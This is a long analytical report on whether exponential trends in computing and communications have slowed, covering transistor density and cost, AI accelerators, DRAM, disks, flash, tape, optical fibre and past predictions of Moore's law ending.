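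The formula for power predicts a change like this. Switching a transistor takes energy proportional to C · V². Under Dennard scaling, each process generation cut this energy to about 0.35 of its previous value, so with a new generation every two years, efficiency would double every 1.3 years. If the voltage does not fall, each generation cuts the energy only to 0.7, and the doubling time is four years. The measured doubling times, 1.57 and 2.6 years, lie between these two cases. Voltages continued to fall slowly after 2000, and designers found other ways to save energy.

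Some of those savings were large. AMD reported in 2020 that its mobile processors had become 31.7 times more efficient in six years, a doubling every 1.2 years. Koomey checked the data and agreed. A laptop is idle most of the time, so engineers can save a lot of energy by switching off unused parts of the chip. This does not help a data-centre chip that calculates all day, and the gains cannot continue once an idle chip uses almost no power.

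### More transistors, but not as many more

Transistor counts kept to Moore's law much longer than clock speeds did. According to *Accounting for Growth in the Information Age*, the first logic chip had 2,300 transistors in 1971 and the Pentium 4 had 42 million in 2000, which works out at a doubling every 2.05 years.

In October 2026, Koomey reported a slowdown in general-purpose processors, using a new database that he has been building with colleagues at MIT. He compared the trend in the geometric mean of each year's transistor counts with a doubling every two years. The database also covers GPUs, and he said it would be officially released at a supercomputing conference in November. An average over many processors is a good measure of what the industry makes, but it can lag behind what is possible if makers choose to sell more small chips.

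The largest chips kept doubling their transistor counts about every two years. Nvidia's H100 has about 1,900 times as many transistors as the Pentium 4 had 22 years earlier. But the H100 is also much larger, at 814 square millimetres compared with 217, so transistor density rose only about 500-fold, doubling roughly every 2.4 years. Even that overstates the progress, because a GPU's repetitive circuits are easier to pack tightly than those of a general-purpose processor.

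On-chip memory has shrunk more slowly than logic. A processor keeps the data it is working on in small, fast memory cells of six transistors each, which have very little unused space left. The transistors in a cell must also match closely, and random differences between them matter more as they shrink. TSMC's densest cell measured 0.021 square micrometres in the N5 process generation of 2020 and was the same size three years later in N3E, although logic had become about 1.6 times denser. If memory fills half of a chip, making the logic 1.6 times denser shrinks the whole chip by only 19%.

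### Whether transistors still get cheaper

Moore's original argument was about cost, and by that measure the trend may have reversed. *Foundry Economics in the AI Age* (Bajarin, 2026) estimates that a billion transistors on a large AI chip cost about $5.40 to make in N5 and will cost about $11 in A16, three generations later. In its model, the cost per transistor stays almost flat up to N3E and then rises. One reason is that factory equipment has become more expensive. Enough equipment to process 50,000 wafers a month cost about $16 billion for N5 and will cost $28 billion to $30 billion for the newest generations, partly because manufacturers can reuse less of their old machinery.

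Bajarin's model is private, and he treats the $11 as the middle of a wide range and is more confident in the direction than in the figure. Factory costs alone cannot explain a doubling, because they rose about 1.8-fold per wafer and each wafer now holds more transistors. The rest has to come from other causes, such as more faulty chips or higher wafer prices, which include the manufacturer's profit. The direction is easier to believe than the size of the increase, because Kressel also writes in an essay for the OECD that the smallest transistors have started to cost more.

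For now, a rise of this size hardly matters to buyers of AI accelerators. At $5.40 per billion, the 80 billion transistors in an H100 cost about $430, or 1.4% of the chip's $30,000 price in 2023. Even if that cost doubled, it would be less than 3% of the price. A doubling would matter more to the maker of a cheap phone chip, who would have more reason to stay on an older process. Bajarin thinks that without AI, this rise in costs might have brought a pause at the leading edge, or at least a drastic slowdown.

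### What chipmakers plan to do next

The Belgian research institute imec publishes a roadmap of future process generations, which it updated in May 2026. Always Be Curious' *Decoding imec's new industry roadmap for Logic innovation* (2026) explains that names such as N2 ("2 nanometres") and A3 ("3 ångströms", or 0.3 nanometres) are marketing, and that two other numbers determine density. One is the gate pitch, the distance from one transistor's gate to the next, which sets the width of a logic cell. The other is the height of the cell. TrendForce's *imec Roadmap Extends to A3 by 2038* (2026) supplies dates and sizes for the generations in between. Multiplying pitch by height gives a rough area for each cell, and from that a relative density:

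| Generation | Expected year | Gate pitch | Cell height | Density compared with N2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| N2 | 2026 | 48 nm | 132 nm | 1 |
| A14 | 2028 | 45 nm | 115 nm | 1.2 |
| A5 | 2035–2036 | 42 nm | 64 nm | 2.4 |
| A3 | 2038 | 39 nm | 50 nm | 3.2 |

On these figures, density grows a little more than threefold in twelve years, doubling about every seven years. Moore's law would give a 64-fold increase over the same period. In the roadmap, the industry's own research institute plans for progress to continue, but at less than a third of the Moore's law rate.

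Almost all of the gain comes from the height of the cell, since the gate pitch shrinks by less than a fifth. Engineers plan to reduce the height mainly by stacking transistors. Logic circuits use transistors in complementary pairs, which today sit side by side. In a complementary field-effect transistor (CFET), one sits on top of the other. imec's *CFET technology moving forward, backed by integration efforts and DTCO studies* reports progress on the hardest part, connecting the buried transistor from the back of the wafer. A new method raised the share of lower transistors that survived manufacturing from 45% to 85%. That is a large improvement for a laboratory but still far from what a product needs, because a chip has billions of transistors and almost all of them must work.

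The dates may slip again. An earlier version of the roadmap, described in Tom's Hardware's *Imec Reveals Sub-1nm Transistor Roadmap, 3D-Stacked CMOS 2.0 Plans*, scheduled stacked transistors for 2028, with the A10 generation. The new version schedules A10 for around 2030 without stacked transistors, which will probably arrive one generation later.

The roadmap also includes gains that cell density does not measure. Manufacturers will deliver power from the back of the chip, which frees space for signal wires on the front. Imec expects that in the 2030s designers will divide a chip into several layers, with only the densest logic made in the newest and most expensive process. This saves money and shortens the distance data travels, but it does not make transistors shrink faster.

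### AI accelerators

While general-purpose processors slowed down, AI accelerators sped up. Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?*, collected specifications for 102 GPUs that Nvidia released for data centres from 2007 to 2025. They fitted an exponential curve to each measure:

| Measure | Growth per year | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
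| 16-bit arithmetic | 62% | 1.43 years |
| 32-bit arithmetic | 51% | 1.67 years |
| 64-bit arithmetic | 20% to 40% | 2.05 to 3.79 years |
| Launch price | 15% | 5.03 years |
| Rated power | 4.6% | 15 years |

GPUs restored the old pace of progress for the arithmetic that AI needs. The 16-bit performance of each year's best GPU grew by 69% a year. Del Sozzo and colleagues note that this is only slightly slower than Intel's desktop processors improved in the late 1990s, when Moore's law and Dennard scaling both held. Efficiency at 16 bits grew by 55% a year, doubling every 1.57 years, the same rate that Koomey found for computers before 2000.

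Performance per dollar did not recover to the same extent. The launch price of the best GPU rose by about 23% a year, and its power consumption rose from 171 watts to 1,100. Among the roughly two-thirds of the 102 chips with a reliable published price, 16-bit performance per dollar grew by 41% a year. That is much faster than the 10% to 12% that rate tests show for general-purpose processors after 2015, but only about half of the 80% they show for the early 2000s. The comparison is rough because the rate-test figures come from real programs and are adjusted for inflation, while the 41% figure comes from specification sheets and is not.

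Estimates of this growth vary with how researchers group the chips. Rahman found that 16-bit performance grew 36% a year, far below 62%. He included many more kinds of hardware, some of it rarely used, and separated ordinary circuits from the specialised ones that Nvidia introduced in 2017. Del Sozzo and colleagues combine the two because Nvidia can fit more of one on a chip by removing some of the other. Their method is better for measuring how much faster the best chip available to buyers became. But a switch from one kind of circuit to another happens only once, so the lower figure may be a better guide to future growth.

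The most recent estimate, from Epoch AI, is that performance per dollar has grown 49% a year since 2023. Unlike the other estimates, it weights each chip by what buyers spent on it. The exact figure depends on how the trend is fitted. Performance per dollar rose about 2.5-fold between the first quarter of 2023 and the last quarter of 2025, which is equivalent to steady growth of about 40% a year. Chips bought in 2024 gave 23% more performance per dollar than those bought in 2023, and chips bought in 2025 gave 91% more than those bought in 2024. The data cover so few product generations that one good or bad year changes the trend considerably.

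Part of the growth also comes from who makes the chips. Google and Amazon design their own accelerators, and Epoch AI counts these at what the companies pay to have them made, without the profit margin that Nvidia's customers pay. On this basis, Google's TPU v6e offered about 2.5 times the performance per dollar of Nvidia's GB300 at the end of 2025. Buyers could therefore get more for their money by moving away from Nvidia, without any improvement in technology, but only once, as with the transition from three chipmakers to one.

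### Where the accelerators' gains came from

Nvidia calls its progress "Huang's law", after its chief executive, Jensen Huang. In 2024 the company claimed a thousandfold gain in eight years, from 19 trillion operations per second on the P100 in 2016 to 20,000 trillion on the B200. Del Sozzo and colleagues object that this compares 16-bit numbers on the P100 with 4-bit numbers on the B200. The gain can therefore be split into parts. The split below uses the figures they report, Nvidia's transistor counts of 15.3 billion for the P100 and 208 billion for the B200, and total silicon areas of 610 and roughly 1,600 square millimetres.

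| Source of the gain | Factor, 2016–2024 |
|---|---|
| Lower precision, from 16 bits to 4 | 4 |
| Skipping zeros | 2 |
| Larger area of silicon | 2.6 |
| Denser transistors | 5.2 |
| Specialised circuits and a faster clock | 9.7 |
| Product | about 1,050 |

The last factor is simply what remains after the others, so it also absorbs their errors.

Lower precision contributed a factor of 4 because a circuit that handles numbers half as long usually works about twice as fast. AI models still work surprisingly well with these shorter numbers. But engineers have already gone from 16 bits to 4, and a number cannot have fewer than one bit, so they can halve the length at most twice more. Del Sozzo and colleagues consider it implausible that precision will keep falling.

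Epoch AI's measure removes most of this effect by multiplying each chip's speed by the number of bits it works with. Some of the effect remains. Nvidia's B300 runs about 3.1 times as fast at 4 bits as at 8, so its score is 56% higher at 4 bits.

Skipping zeros lets the hardware leave out half of the multiplications, but only when at least two of every four neighbouring values are zero. Many programs never meet this condition, and those that do already get the twofold gain.

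Specialised circuits made the largest difference. An ordinary GPU core multiplies two numbers and adds a third in each step. Each of the Tensor Cores that Nvidia introduced in 2017 does 64 of these operations per step, by multiplying two 4 × 4 blocks of numbers and adding a third block. The chip therefore uses less of its energy and area to handle instructions. Later versions work on larger blocks and improve efficiency somewhat further, but the gains shrink as arithmetic takes up more of the chip.

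Nvidia made room for these circuits partly by cutting back on circuits that other users need. Its GPUs' performance at 64 bits, the precision that many scientific simulations such as climate models require, peaked with the H100 in 2022 and has fallen since. By 2025, AMD's best GPU was 63 times as fast as Nvidia's at this precision.

The gain from larger packages is the easiest to repeat. The machines that print circuits cannot expose more than about 850 square millimetres at a time, so for the B200 Nvidia joined two large pieces of silicon and made them work as one chip. Manufacturers can also join four or eight. This makes each package faster, but it takes more silicon, power and cooling, so it does little for performance per dollar or per watt. A buyer could get much the same result from two smaller chips, though the connection between them would be slower.

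Denser transistors lower cost and improve efficiency when the manufacturing process does not become too expensive, and imec's roadmap shows density continuing to rise. But at a doubling every seven years, density would grow by a factor of only 2.2 in eight years, compared with 5.2 between 2016 and 2024. If density follows the roadmap and precision falls once more, from 4 bits to 2, the two together would provide a factor of about 4.4 by 2032. For Nvidia to claim another thousandfold gain, larger packages, better circuits and everything else would then have to supply a factor of about 240, up from about 50 between 2016 and 2024.

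## What happened to memory, storage and communications

Fast processors are useful only if memory and networks can supply them with data. From 2012 to 2022, Nvidia's GPUs became about 80 times faster at 64-bit arithmetic, but their memory bandwidth grew only 17-fold. Engineers call this gap the memory wall. The view that progress sustains itself does not easily explain it, because people who buy processors need memory just as much.

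### Main memory

Computers keep the data they are working on in DRAM (dynamic random-access memory). Each bit is an electric charge in a tiny capacitor, which a transistor connects to the rest of the chip. AI Impacts' *Trends in DRAM price per gigabyte* uses two datasets. In the longer one, the price of a gigabyte fell by 36% a year after inflation from 1957 to 2018, halving about every 1.5 years. DRAM went on sale only in 1970, so the earliest prices are for magnetic cores and other older memories, and the trend continued through the switch to DRAM.

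From 2010 onwards the price fell by only 15% a year in the same dataset and by 12% in the other, so a tenfold fall takes 14 to 18 years instead of five. *The Future of Memory* (Dayo, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes the cost per byte as flat for over a decade, and *Towards Memory Specialization* (2025) puts the stagnation at 15 years. "Flat" is an exaggeration for the 2010s, since even a fall of 12% a year cuts the price by about two-thirds in nine years. But the old trend did end around 2010, according to both papers and the price data.

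The main obstacle is the capacitor. It has to hold enough charge for the chip to detect, so when engineers make it narrower they also have to make it taller. Etching deep, narrow holes for billions of capacitors is slow and expensive. The transistor also needs a complicated shape so that very little charge leaks away. Manufacturers can still shrink the cells, but each cell costs as much to make as before. Dayo and colleagues see no plan in the industry that would reduce the cost much within five years. Stacking cells in many layers would fit more on a chip, but nobody yet knows what that would cost.

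Bandwidth has improved more than cost. One stack of high-bandwidth memory (HBM), the DRAM next to the processor in AI accelerators, delivered 128 gigabytes per second in 2013 and delivers 2,048 in 2026, a doubling every 3.25 years. HBM's shorter connections also save energy. Sending a bit takes about 2,000 femtojoules (one femtojoule is 10⁻¹⁵ joules) with HBM, compared with 10,000 for an ordinary memory module on a circuit board. But *Towards Memory Specialization* predicts that stacks will stop growing at about 20 chips because taller ones are too complicated and expensive to package. Stacks of 12 are already on the market, so extra layers could add only about two-thirds more capacity.

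DRAM delay has improved little. *Tiered-Latency DRAM* (2018) reports that over eleven years the cost per bit fell 16-fold, while the two main delays in reading a cell fell by only 26% and 31%. Patterson found the same pattern across computing, and it held in DRAM even while prices were still falling quickly.

### The shortage of 2025 and 2026

In 2025 memory prices started to rise steeply. According to TechRadar's *Memory price skyrockets*, the contract price of a common 16-gigabit chip rose from $8.70 in October 2025 to $48 in September 2026. The price of an older type of chip rose even more on the spot market, where buyers pay for immediate delivery. PC Gamer's *RAM spot prices are down by 5%* gives a price of about $3.20 in March 2025 and $74.10 about a year later, after a small dip.

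The price rise came almost entirely from demand for AI. In the third quarter of 2026, manufacturers' DRAM revenue was 369% higher than a year earlier, but they shipped only about 4% more bits, so the average bit cost about 4.5 times as much. Companies bought HBM for accelerators and ordinary memory for the servers that run AI agents, and the same factories make both. Manufacturers could not expand production quickly, and the first of Micron's new factories in Idaho will not produce wafers until mid-2027. Phone and PC makers had to compete for the remaining supply, and phone and PC shipments each fell by about 20%.

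An analyst at the market research company Counterpoint said that DRAM once cost 20 to 30 cents per gigabit. The average is now $1.90. At the slow rates of price decline since 2010, a rise of that size undoes 12 to 16 years of progress.

Whether this is a cycle or a change of trend depends on what happened to manufacturing costs. Micron's gross margin, which also covers its flash memory, reached 86.8%, so products that sold for $100 cost about $13 to make. If competition brought the margin down to 40%, the same products would sell for $22. Most of the price is therefore profit from scarcity, and manufacturing costs have not risen nearly as much as prices. Harvard professor Willy Shih points out that earlier memory booms all ended when new factories opened, and he expects new supply in late 2027 or 2028.

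This boom may last longer than usual. Micron has signed 26 agreements that require customers to pay for memory for several years even if they no longer want it, and it estimates that these will cover more than 35% of its revenue through 2030. SK hynix expects the shortage to last through 2030, though it profits when customers believe this. Citi expects the DRAM shortage to peak in the last quarter of 2027, when demand will exceed supply by 13.9%, according to Financiarul's *Memoria DDR4 s-a scumpit cu 24% în contracte*. *DRAM price gains fall short as supply shrinks up to 50%* (Han, 2026) cites industry sources who expect leading manufacturers to supply 30% to 50% less over the next two or three quarters. Prices are still rising, but more slowly. Evertiq's *AI keeps memory prices climbing in Q4 as consumer demand weakens* (2026) reports a forecast that conventional DRAM prices will rise 10%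 to 15% in the fourth quarter.

The best reading is that an unusually large price cycle has arrived on top of a long-term trend that changed around 2010. *The Kernel's Write* (2026) draws the same distinction, arguing that new factories may end the price spike but will not end the plateau in cost per bit, which the capacitor causes. Manufacturers now have far more money for research than they had two years ago, so if the plateau continues, lack of funding will be a poor explanation for it.

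### Magnetic disks and Kryder's law

A disk drive records each bit by magnetising a small patch of a spinning platter. IBM's first drive, in 1956, stored 2,000 bits per square inch. By 2005, drives stored 100 billion. Density had doubled about every 1.9 years on average for half a century, and around 2003 it was doubling every year. Scientific American's *Kryder's Law* (2005) named the trend after Mark Kryder, who ran research at the drive maker Seagate.

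Progress then slowed sharply. *NAND, HDD and Tape Storage Technology Trends* (Lauhoff and Decad, 2024) and *Data Storage Trends* (Lauhoff and Shahidi, 2026) contain figures for disks and flash memory. Their prices are total revenue divided by total capacity sold.

| Year | Disk density, billion bits per square inch | Disk, dollars per terabyte | Flash, dollars per terabyte | Flash price as a multiple of disk price |
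|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2008 | 380 | 272 | 3,333 | 12 |
| 2012 | 750 | 100 | 780 | 8 |
| 2018 | 1,200 | 28 | 252 | 9 |
| 2023 | 1,200–1,400 | 16 | 50 | 3 |
| 2025 | 2,130 | 15 | 66 | 4 |

From 2012 to 2025 disk density grew by only 8.5% a year, while the price per terabyte fell by 13% a year. Part of the difference comes from manufacturers putting more platters in each drive. Another part arises because the price is an average across drives. Laptop buyers switched to flash, so the drives still on sale are mostly large ones for data centres, which cost less per terabyte, and the average can fall even if no particular drive gets cheaper.

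Physics explains much of the slowdown. Each patch consists of many magnetic grains, and a smaller patch needs smaller grains to stay readable. But when grains are too small, random heat can flip them and destroy the data. Manufacturers can use a material that holds its magnetism more firmly, but then the recording head is too weak to magnetise it. Heat-assisted recording gets around this by warming each spot with a laser just before writing. Rosenthal (2026), in *Library of Congress Storage Architecture Meeting 2026*, notes that Seagate began shipping such drives in quantity only in early 2025, after more than 25 years of work and 14 years after a laboratory demonstration. The technology worked, but it arrived more than a decade late, and density stagnated in the meantime.

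In 2009 Kryder projected that hard drive density would keep growing by 40% a year, so that in 2020 a small two-platter drive would hold 40 terabytes and cost about $40. The largest drive described in Tom's Hardware's *Seagate begins shipping 44TB hard drives with HAMR tech to data centers* (2026) holds 44 terabytes on ten larger platters. At the 2025 average price, 40 terabytes cost about $600.

Rosenthal thinks heat-assisted recording might speed up progress again, and the jump in density between 2023 and 2025 fits that view. Seagate's own plans are more modest. *Mass Capacity Storage in an AI Era* (Trantham, 2026) shows planned drive capacity rising from 30 to 36 terabytes in 2024 to more than 80 terabytes in the early 2030s, or roughly 10% a year. Going from 10 billion to 3 trillion bits per square inch shrinks a bit from 803 by 80 nanometres to 21 by 10, and the sensor that reads it has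 to shrink almost as much.

The slowdown matters a great deal to anyone who wants to keep data. The Register (2014) describes an assumption once common in the industry, that a customer who could afford to store something for a few years could afford to store it forever. Suppose an archive replaces its disks every five years, and ignore interest and electricity. If the price falls by a fraction k each year, the cost of all the disks it will ever buy, as a multiple of the first purchase, is

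1 / (1 − (1 − k)⁵)

If storage prices fall 40% a year, storing data forever costs only 8% more than storing it for the first five years. If they fall 13% a year, it costs about twice as much. If prices stop falling, the total cost grows without limit.

### Flash and tape

Flash memory stores a bit as trapped charge, with no moving parts. It replaced disks in phones and most laptops, where speed and size matter more than the price per terabyte. After this technology jump, flash improved faster than disks had. Its density grew by 31% a year from 2012 to 2025. Manufacturers did this by stacking cells vertically, now in hundreds of layers, and by storing several bits in each cell.

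The second method quickly runs into diminishing returns. A cell that stores b bits has to distinguish 2ᵇ levels of charge. Going from one bit to two doubles the capacity and needs four levels, but going from three to four adds only a third and needs sixteen. Those sixteen levels are so close together that errors become common and the cell wears out sooner. Each extra layer also takes more processing, so cost fell by only 17% a year while density grew by 31%.

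Flash has not replaced disks for bulk storage. In 2025 manufacturers shipped about 1,645 exabytes (million terabytes) of disk capacity and about 1,000 of flash. The shortage made flash more expensive relative to disks after 2023, although disk prices have since risen too. The storage researcher Ethan Miller expects flash to keep getting cheaper even after engineers run out of ways to improve the cells, because factories will have paid off their equipment by then. Flash could then replace disks for archives, but price declines from paid-off equipment will not restart exponential growth.

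Magnetic tape, which is older than either, is still improving quickly, because a technology's distance from its limits matters more than its age. Tape's density grew by 19% a year from 2012 to 2025, more than twice as fast as that of disks. These figures come from people who work on tape at IBM, but the growth has a sound explanation. Tape stores about 20 billion bits per square inch, roughly a hundredth as many as disks, so its engineers can use methods that disk makers developed years ago.

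### From the telegraph to optical fibre

Communication has a longer record than computing, and very different technologies can be compared on the route across the Atlantic. The table uses 30 bits per word for telegraphs and 64,000 bits per second for each telephone circuit, the standard rate for a digital call. Microwave towers could not cross the ocean, so that row describes a link across the United States.

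| Link | Year | Bits per second | Kind of step |
|---|---|---|---|
| First Atlantic telegraph cable | 1858 | 0.05 | Jump, from ships to electricity |
| Its durable replacement | 1866 | 4 | Refinement |
| Microwave towers, New York to San Francisco | 1951 | 31 million per radio channel | Jump to high-frequency radio |
| TAT-1 telephone cable | 1956 | 2.3 million | Jump to cables with built-in amplifiers |
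| Intelsat I satellite | 1965 | 15 million | Jump to space |
| TAT-8 | 1988 | 560 million | Jump to light in glass |
| TAT-12/13 | 1996 | 10 billion | Refinement, amplifying light directly |
| Dunant | 2021 | 250 trillion | Refinement, with more wavelengths and fibres |

The first transatlantic telegraph cable was so slow that a 98-word greeting from Queen Victoria took about 16 hours, and it failed within weeks. The first transatlantic telephone cable came ninety years after the first lasting telegraph cable, mainly because a voice signal needs amplifiers along the cable, and engineers had to build vacuum tubes for them that would work for decades on the sea bed.

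From 1866 to 1988, the capacity of the best link in the table doubled about every 4.5 years, with jumps to amplified cable, satellites and fibre. From 1988 to 2021 it doubled every 1.8 years, entirely through improvements to fibre. As with the transistor, the fastest progress came from decades of refining one very good technology that had enormous room for improvement when it arrived. Jumps to new technologies mattered because they provided that room, but a series of jumps did not by itself produce a steady rate of progress.

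### Edholm's and Keck's laws

In 2004 the magazine IEEE Spectrum described Edholm's law, named after Phil Edholm of the equipment maker Nortel. He had observed that the data rates of wired, portable and mobile connections were all doubling about every 18 months, with the slower kinds trailing the faster ones by a predictable lag. He expected the slower kinds to catch up eventually.

Edholm's law has not held for wired networks. Ethernet, the usual standard for local wired networks, went from 10 megabits per second in 1983 to 10 gigabits in 2002, doubling every 1.9 years. It then took until 2024 to reach 800 gigabits, doubling only every 3.5 years. At Edholm's rate, it would have gone from 10 gigabits in 2002 to about 260 terabits per second in 2024.

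Mobile data speeds grew faster. Phones offered 9.6 kilobits per second in the early 1990s, and the 5G standard of about 2020 specifies a peak of 20 gigabits per second, a doubling roughly every 16 months. No ordinary user gets that peak, because everyone near an antenna shares the same radio spectrum. The standard requires only about 100 megabits per second for a typical user in a dense city, which implies a doubling time of about two years. Edholm was right that wireless would gain on wired connections, though partly because growth in wired speeds slowed.

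Keck's law describes the capacity of a single optical fibre and is named after Donald Keck, who helped to invent fibre clear enough for long distances. That capacity grew about ten-millionfold between 1980 and the mid-2010s, doubling every year and a half. *Media Monitor* lists Keck's law among the trends now flattening, and submarine cables show the same flattening. MAREA, laid in 2017, was designed for 20 terabits per second on each of its eight fibre pairs. Anjana, a newer cable between South Carolina and Spain, is designed for the same 20 terabits per pair and reaches a total of 480 by using 24 pairs.

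### Why one fibre has a limit

In 1948 Claude Shannon, a mathematician at Bell Labs, worked out how much information a noisy channel can carry without errors. For a fibre, which can carry separate signals in two polarisations of light, the limit is

C = 2 · B · log₂(1 + S/N)

where C is the capacity in bits per second, B is the bandwidth in hertz (the range of frequencies in use), S is the signal power and N is the noise power. The usual optical amplifiers cover about 5 trillion hertz. If the signal is 100 times as strong as the noise, the capacity is 2 × 5 × 6.66, or about 67 terabits per second.

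The logarithm makes extra power a poor way to gain capacity. Doubling the signal raises the limit only to about 77 terabits, or 15% more. Glass adds a second problem, because intense light slightly changes the speed at which light travels through it. Each signal therefore distorts itself and its neighbours. This distortion grows with the cube of the power, so a reasonable approximation is

S/N = P / (A + ηP³)

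where P is the power sent into the fibre, A is the noise from the amplifiers and η measures how strongly the glass distorts the signal. The ratio is highest when ηP³ is half of A. Beyond that point more power makes things worse. Doubling the power from its best level cuts the signal-to-noise ratio by 40%. A receiver can correct some of the distortion, but much of it depends on data in neighbouring channels that the receiver cannot see.

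Engineers have therefore turned to sending more signals side by side. Different wavelengths, or colours, of light can share one fibre. This made communication much cheaper in the 1990s, because one optical amplifier could boost dozens of wavelengths at once, whereas older systems needed separate electronics for each signal every few tens of kilometres. Once the amplifier's range of wavelengths is full, adding more signals requires another kind of amplifier, another fibre, or another core, which is a separate light-carrying path within the same strand of glass.

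Parallel fibres work well technically. A submarine cable's amplifiers get their electricity from the ends of the cable, so power is scarce. Suppose one fibre has a signal-to-noise ratio of 10. Dividing its power between two fibres gives each a ratio of 5, and together they carry 49% more data for the same power (2 × log₂(6) instead of log₂(11)).

The cost per bit falls much less. Suppose that laying a cable costs $100 million however many fibres it contains, and that each set of fibres, amplifiers, lasers and receivers costs another $100 million. A cable with one set costs $200 million. A cable with two sets costs $300 million and carries twice as much, so the cost per bit falls by a quarter. With four sets it falls by another sixth, but it can never fall below half the original unless each set gets cheaper.

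Laboratory records also depend on parallel paths. In 2024 a team led by Japan's National Institute of Information and Communications Technology sent 402 terabits per second through 50 km of standard fibre by using six bands of wavelengths. The institute had reached 22,900 terabits per second in 2023, but with a special fibre that had 38 cores, each carrying three patterns of light. This made 114 paths, each carrying about 200 terabits per second. Deployed ocean cables carry much less per fibre because noise and distortion build up over thousands of kilometres.

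### New York to London

Delay has a much harder limit than capacity. New York and London are about 5,570 km apart, and light in a vacuum covers that distance in

5,570 / 299,792 = 0.0186 seconds

or about 19 milliseconds. Light in glass travels about 1.47 times more slowly and needs about 27. The fastest cable on the route, Hibernia Express, opened in 2015 with a round trip of just under 59 milliseconds, or 29.5 each way. It cost around $300 million, and financial traders were willing to pay heavily for a saving of a few milliseconds over older cables.

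No cable of ordinary glass can save more than about another two milliseconds, however much traders would pay. The only substantial gain left would come from hollow-core fibre, which guides light through air instead of glass. Recent versions lose less light than glass does. An ocean cable of this kind would avoid most of the distortion that limits capacity, and could cut the delay by about a third. That gain in speed could happen only once, because light already travels almost as fast in air as in a vacuum.

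Delay did not fall steadily with older technologies either. Satellites increased capacity but made delay far worse, because a signal to a geostationary satellite and back travels at least 71,600 km, which takes about 240 milliseconds. Traders sending data between Chicago and New York have gone back to microwave towers, which carry much less data than fibre but deliver it sooner because the signal travels through air in a nearly straight line.

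### The fibre glut

In the late 1990s, investors were confident that demand for communication would grow almost without limit. The US Commerce Department reported in 1998 that internet traffic "doubles every 100 days". More than a dozen companies built expensive networks based on such claims, according to an article reposted by Neowin.

Andrew Odlyzko, a mathematician then at AT&T, checked the figures and found that the claim had been roughly true for a short time. He estimates in *Measurements and Mismeasurements and the Dynamics of Data Traffic Growth* that traffic on US backbones, the main long-distance links of the internet, rose from 16 terabytes a month at the end of 1994 to 1,500 at the end of 1996, almost tenfold a year. After that it roughly doubled each year. In *Internet growth*, Odlyzko calls even this slower rate unprecedented. But doubling every 100 days means growing about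 12.6-fold a year. Over four years, that would multiply traffic by almost 25,000, compared with 16 if it doubled each year.

UUNET, one of the largest internet carriers, was a major source of the myth. Its chief scientist claimed in 2000 that its network was growing tenfold a year. Odlyzko extrapolated that rate backwards from the company's own slides and found that its network in 1994 would have equalled about five miles of a single 622-megabit line, which was implausible.

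Investors made a further mistake by applying the internet's growth rate to all communication. At the end of 1997 the internet used only 10% of the capacity of US long-distance networks. Private data lines used 45% and were growing by about 40% a year, while voice calls used the other 45% and were growing by 10%. Starting from a total of 100, four years of growth at these rates gives

10 × 2⁴ + 45 × 1.4⁴ + 45 × 1.1⁴ ≈ 399

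so total demand should have grown about fourfold, and it did. Over the same four years companies laid five times as many miles of fibre, and better equipment allowed each fibre to carry about 100 times as much. Potential capacity therefore grew about 500-fold. If internet traffic really had doubled every 100 days, total demand would have grown almost 2,500-fold, and even this enormous supply would have been too small. Builders responded sensibly to a false number.

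Coffman and Odlyzko's *Growth of the Internet* (2001) dates the crash to 2000, when investors realised how far capacity exceeded traffic. Global Crossing, which had laid cables around the world, went bankrupt in January 2002, and WorldCom, which owned UUNET, followed in July. American carriers cut their capital spending by roughly half between 2000 and 2003. The next transatlantic cable after 2003 was Hibernia Express, in 2015.

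Prices kept falling throughout. In 2002 a company paid about $150 a month for each megabit per second of its connection to the wider internet, and by the mid-2010s the price in large cities was below $1. The price fell by more than 30% a year for over a decade, although much of the early decline came from bankrupt owners selling capacity for less than it had cost to build. Users' savings were limited because long-distance transport was already a small part of their bills. Odlyzko estimated its total cost at about $2 billion a year in a US connectivity market of $15 billion, so even free backbones would have cut costs by only 13%. Most of the expense was in local connections, where companies had not built excess capacity.

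Technical progress slowed but did not stop. Commercial systems sent 10 gigabits per second on each wavelength before the crash, and 100 gigabits became practical only in about 2010. The improvement came from coherent receivers, which measure the phase of light as well as its brightness. Owners could install them at the ends of a cable without touching the fibre on the sea bed, so old cables carried much more data, which delayed the need for new ones. Coherent receivers need very fast chips to correct the distortions that light picks up in the glass. The biggest advance in fibre after the crash therefore depended partly on Moore's law, and engineers could not have made it in 2001 at a price any carrier would have paid.

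## How predictions of continuation and of an end turned out

Optimists often cite failed predictions that Moore's law was about to end. In The Economist's *Double, double, toil and trouble*, Peter Lee of Microsoft Research jokes that the number of people predicting the law's death doubles every two years. Sceptics often cite trends that were expected to continue but didn't, and both sides have many examples.

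### Predicted ends

| Year | Prediction | Main reason given | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mid-1970s | Engineers thought details of 3 micrometres were almost the limit | Coarse light, too few impurity atoms, heat | Progress sped up |
| 1996 | Newspapers and magazines expected a possible end within about a decade | A factory cost nearly $1 billion | Transistor counts kept doubling, but clock speeds stalled around 2005 |
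| 1999–2000 | An Intel researcher saw the law "in serious danger" | No known way to make the next features | Density rose about 500-fold by 2022 |
| 2001 | Kurzweil expected the law to end by 2019 | Flat circuits would reach their limits | Density grew more slowly, but stacked logic had not taken over |
| 2003 | A physicist expected extrapolation to fail after 2020 | Factory costs, single impurity atoms | Growth slowed, mostly for other reasons |
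| 2007 | Moore expected an end in 10 to 15 years | Physical limits | Growth slowed at about that time |

The alarm of 1999 and 2000 came from inside the industry. Chips then had features of 180 nanometres. The industry's roadmap set a target of 100 by 2005 but listed problems on the way that had "no known solutions". MIT Technology Review's *A Collection of Articles*, a special issue on possible successors to silicon, argued that this time there was good reason to take the warnings seriously. Chipmakers solved the problems. One purpose of the roadmap was to find unsolved problems years in advance, so a list of them was weak evidence that progress was about to end.

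The physicist in the table is Hoi-Kwong Lo of the University of Toronto. In *Why Quantum Information Processing*, Lo (2003) gave two reasons why Moore's law could not continue. The first was that the cost of a factory doubled with every chip generation and might reach $40 billion by 2010, about a tenth of the whole chip market. That estimate was far too high, since even the newest generations in 2026 need only $28 billion to $30 billion of equipment for a large factory. Lo assumed that costs would double about twice as fast as under Rock's law. At the rate given by Rock's law, a factory that cost $3 billion in 2003 would have cost about $10 billion in 2010.

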